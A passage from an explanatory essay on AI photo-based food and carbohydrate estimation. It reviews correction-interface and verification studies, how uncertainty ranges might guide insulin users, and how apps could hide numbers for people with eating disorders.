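How much work a correction takes depends a good deal on the design. In *Toward Low-Burden Image-Based Dietary Assessment Through Human-AI Collaborative Correction*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave 30 people food records with planted errors. With the usual method, participants searched a database, chose an entry and edited the portion. With the new method, they said or typed what was wrong, tapped one of several suggested corrections or picked a portion from pictures. The AI then rewrote the record and the participant checked it.

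| | Search and edit | Tell the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Workload score | 55.0 | 35.8 |
| Time (seconds) | 318 | 251 |
| Clicks | 44 | 21 |

Nine in ten participants preferred the new method, and their corrected records had smaller calorie errors. But everyone used the old method first, so some of the gain may come from practice. The researchers also told participants what the food was and how the cook had prepared it. The study therefore shows that people can fix a mistake faster once they know about it, but not that they would notice it.

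An app can also save users effort by asking a question only when the answer could change a decision. If the range for a packaged snack is 9 to 12 g, the possible doses at 1 unit per 10 g differ by only 0.3 units, so there is no point in asking. If the range for a plate of food covers 3.5 units, spending ten seconds with a kitchen scale seems worthwhile.

### Checks that expose a mistake

A range reflects the usual errors, but it doesn't show users that the model has mistaken scrambled eggs for pasta, as Claude did in the Gothenburg test. A list of the foods and their amounts lets users quickly spot that mistake and see what is missing. The list works best when it is short, given what Steyvers and colleagues found about long explanations.

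Software can do part of the checking before the user sees anything. *Improving Image-Based Nutrition Estimation Through Multimodal Food-Item Verification and Recovery*, from Purdue University, describes a method that treats the AI's first reading of the picture as something to test:

1. A vision-language model lists the visible foods.
2. Segmentation software marks a region of the picture for each one.
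3. The model looks at each region again and judges separately whether it shows the right food and whether it shows enough of that food to estimate a portion.
4. The model reviews the whole picture for gaps and for foods missing from the list.
5. The software searches once more for anything missing, with a lower threshold for accepting a region. The model then checks the new regions without being told what the search was for, which makes it less likely to see what it expects.
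6. The model labels the meal as visually complete, mostly covered or in need of manual review.

If the model cannot determine a food's portion size, the software marks the meal as incomplete instead of filling in a typical weight. This is more useful than rejecting the whole picture, because the user learns which food to weigh.

The researchers ran the method on 2,448 meals with two open models. In a hand-checked sample of 150 Australian meals per model, the share of foods that Gemma 4 found rose from 93.0% to 94.3%, and the share of its listed foods that were correct rose from 98.4% to 98.6%. Qwen3.5's list became more accurate, rising from 90.5% to 93.7% correct, but the model found hardly any more of the food. Most of the benefit came from better evidence for foods already on the list, and the second search added very few new ones. The sample included only meals that the method had labelled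 visually complete, so it gives little evidence about difficult meals.

Gemma labelled 55% of all the meals complete and Qwen 77%, using the same pictures, so the label depends partly on how strictly each model applies it. The label is also weak evidence of accuracy. Among the Australian meals that Qwen labelled complete, the average error was 164 kcal when every food had passed both checks and 181 kcal otherwise. An app that showed a green tick for "complete" would encourage users to think the estimate was correct.

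### Why the middle of the range may not be the safest figure

Entering 60 g makes sense if overestimating by 10 g is as bad as underestimating by the same amount. With insulin, an overestimate is usually more dangerous.

Decision theory has a simple rule for such cases. Suppose each gram of overestimate does a times as much harm as a gram of underestimate. Raising the chosen figure by one gram adds harm a if the true value lies below the figure, and removes harm 1 if it lies above. The two balance when:

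P(true value below the figure) = 1 / (1 + a)

If overestimates and underestimates are equally harmful, the best figure is the median, here 60 g. If overestimates are three times as harmful as underestimates, the best figure has only a 25% chance of being too high. On a 20-dot display, counting five dots from the left gives that figure, which is about 53 g for this plate.

This arithmetic isn't a way to set anyone's dose, because the value of a is invented and the real one changes from meal to meal. Overestimating matters more before a drive, a run or a night's sleep, and less when glucose is already high. Harm also doesn't grow evenly with each gram of error, since the young people in the meal experiments tolerated a 10 g error much better than a 20 g one.

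If overestimates become dangerous at about 20 g, the width of the range matters more than its centre. With a central estimate of 60 g and the same bell curve as before, entering 60 g has about a 1% chance of overestimating by 20 g or more if the range is 45 to 80 g, and about a 17% chance if the range is 30 to 120 g. A user who sees only "60 g" can't tell which case applies.

It would be a mistake for an app to quietly lower its figure to be safe, because a constant underestimate raises glucose over time and can mislead the clinic about the patient's insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio. The patient may also already be lowering the figure, in which case it is reduced twice. Kay and colleagues describe a more open solution for their bus app, a "risk slider" that moves the displayed time to match the risk a passenger accepts. They also cite an experiment on salting icy roads in which people who saw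 probabilities made better decisions than people who were told only the best action. For insulin, the patient and the clinic would have to agree on the setting, and the app should keep showing the unadjusted range beside the adjusted figure.

### What insulin users need

For people who dose insulin by carbohydrate, the evidence favours showing a central estimate within a range tested on weighed meals, a short list of foods and amounts, and a prompt to check the food that matters most. The prompt should ask for something the user can look up or measure, because a question like "Is this right?" encourages the user to say yes. For the cheese sandwich in Diabettech's experiment, asking "How much carbohydrate does the packet list for one slice?" would have corrected all four models' estimates.

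Some users will ignore the range, because a dose calculator has one box for carbohydrate and the middle number is the easiest to type. The results on width from van der Bles and colleagues suggest that this will be common, and interval bars did not help bus passengers much either. Even if most people skip the range, it can still help someone who notices that it is twice as wide as usual. The app could also make a wide range harder to miss by withholding the central figure until the user has checked the main food. Kim and colleagues cite a study of house prices in which a dot display of an AI system's uncertainty made people slow down and think more analytically, so dots might have the same effect for large or unusual meals.

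Other users will not want to see the uncertainty. Five people in the bus survey feared they would be blamed for a wrong decision if the app showed them the odds. Patients have more reason to fear this, because a range can look like the company's way of shifting responsibility onto them. Showing the range along with practical help in narrowing it would be fairer.

The most serious objection is that a range from an untested system is worse than no range, because it looks carefully measured. Lian's ranges almost always failed on trays, yet they looked as trustworthy there as on familiar dishes, where they worked. A developer should therefore state what kinds of meal the range was tested on, recheck it after each model change, and withhold it when a photograph looks unlike the test meals. Without a tested range, "I'm not sure, please weigh the rice" is better than invented limits, because it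 claims less and because a plain first-person hedge prompted some people to check in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

### People with eating disorders

A calorie range could make things worse for someone who restricts their food. Suppose a planned meal contains 612 kcal and an app shows "500 to 750 kcal". A patient who is afraid of eating too much may count the meal as 750 kcal and eat only 82% of it to keep their count at 612. If the app had shown only the correct figure, "612 kcal", the same patient might have eaten the whole meal. Showing the estimate as 20 dots would give them 20 numbers to worry about, and asking about cooking oil would draw attention to the ingredient they may fear most.

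Showing uncertainty can make people less anxious. In an experiment that Kay and colleagues cite, drivers of an electric car worried less about running out of charge when the display showed the remaining distance as a gradient instead of a single number. But any honest information helps drivers reach their destination, whereas a patient whose illness centres on counting may be better off without it.

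The more promising option is to show no numbers. The app could store the photograph as a diary entry and ask about hunger, mood or company, with any analysis visible only to the clinician, if to anyone. It would also have to remove substitutes such as a red bar or a "light meal" label, which can have the same effect as a calorie count. If a chatbot knew that the user didn't want numbers, it could decline to give the calories in a plate and still talk about the meal.

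An app usually won't know which users have an eating disorder, and guessing from a photograph would be unreliable and intrusive. Instead, patients could turn on a setting that hides the numbers, perhaps together with a therapist. This won't stop anyone determined to find a number, because they can download another app, but it may help people who are trying to stop counting and don't want to be shown counts. Patients' accounts and clinical judgement support this design, and a trial could compare it with an ordinary tracker among people already in treatment.

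People with both type 1 diabetes and an eating disorder cannot avoid numbers entirely. An app could show them carbohydrate and hide calories, fat and weight, or show only a meal size if their insulin pump accepts one. Their diabetes and eating disorder teams would need to choose together, because hiding carbohydrate figures could make the insulin dose less safe.
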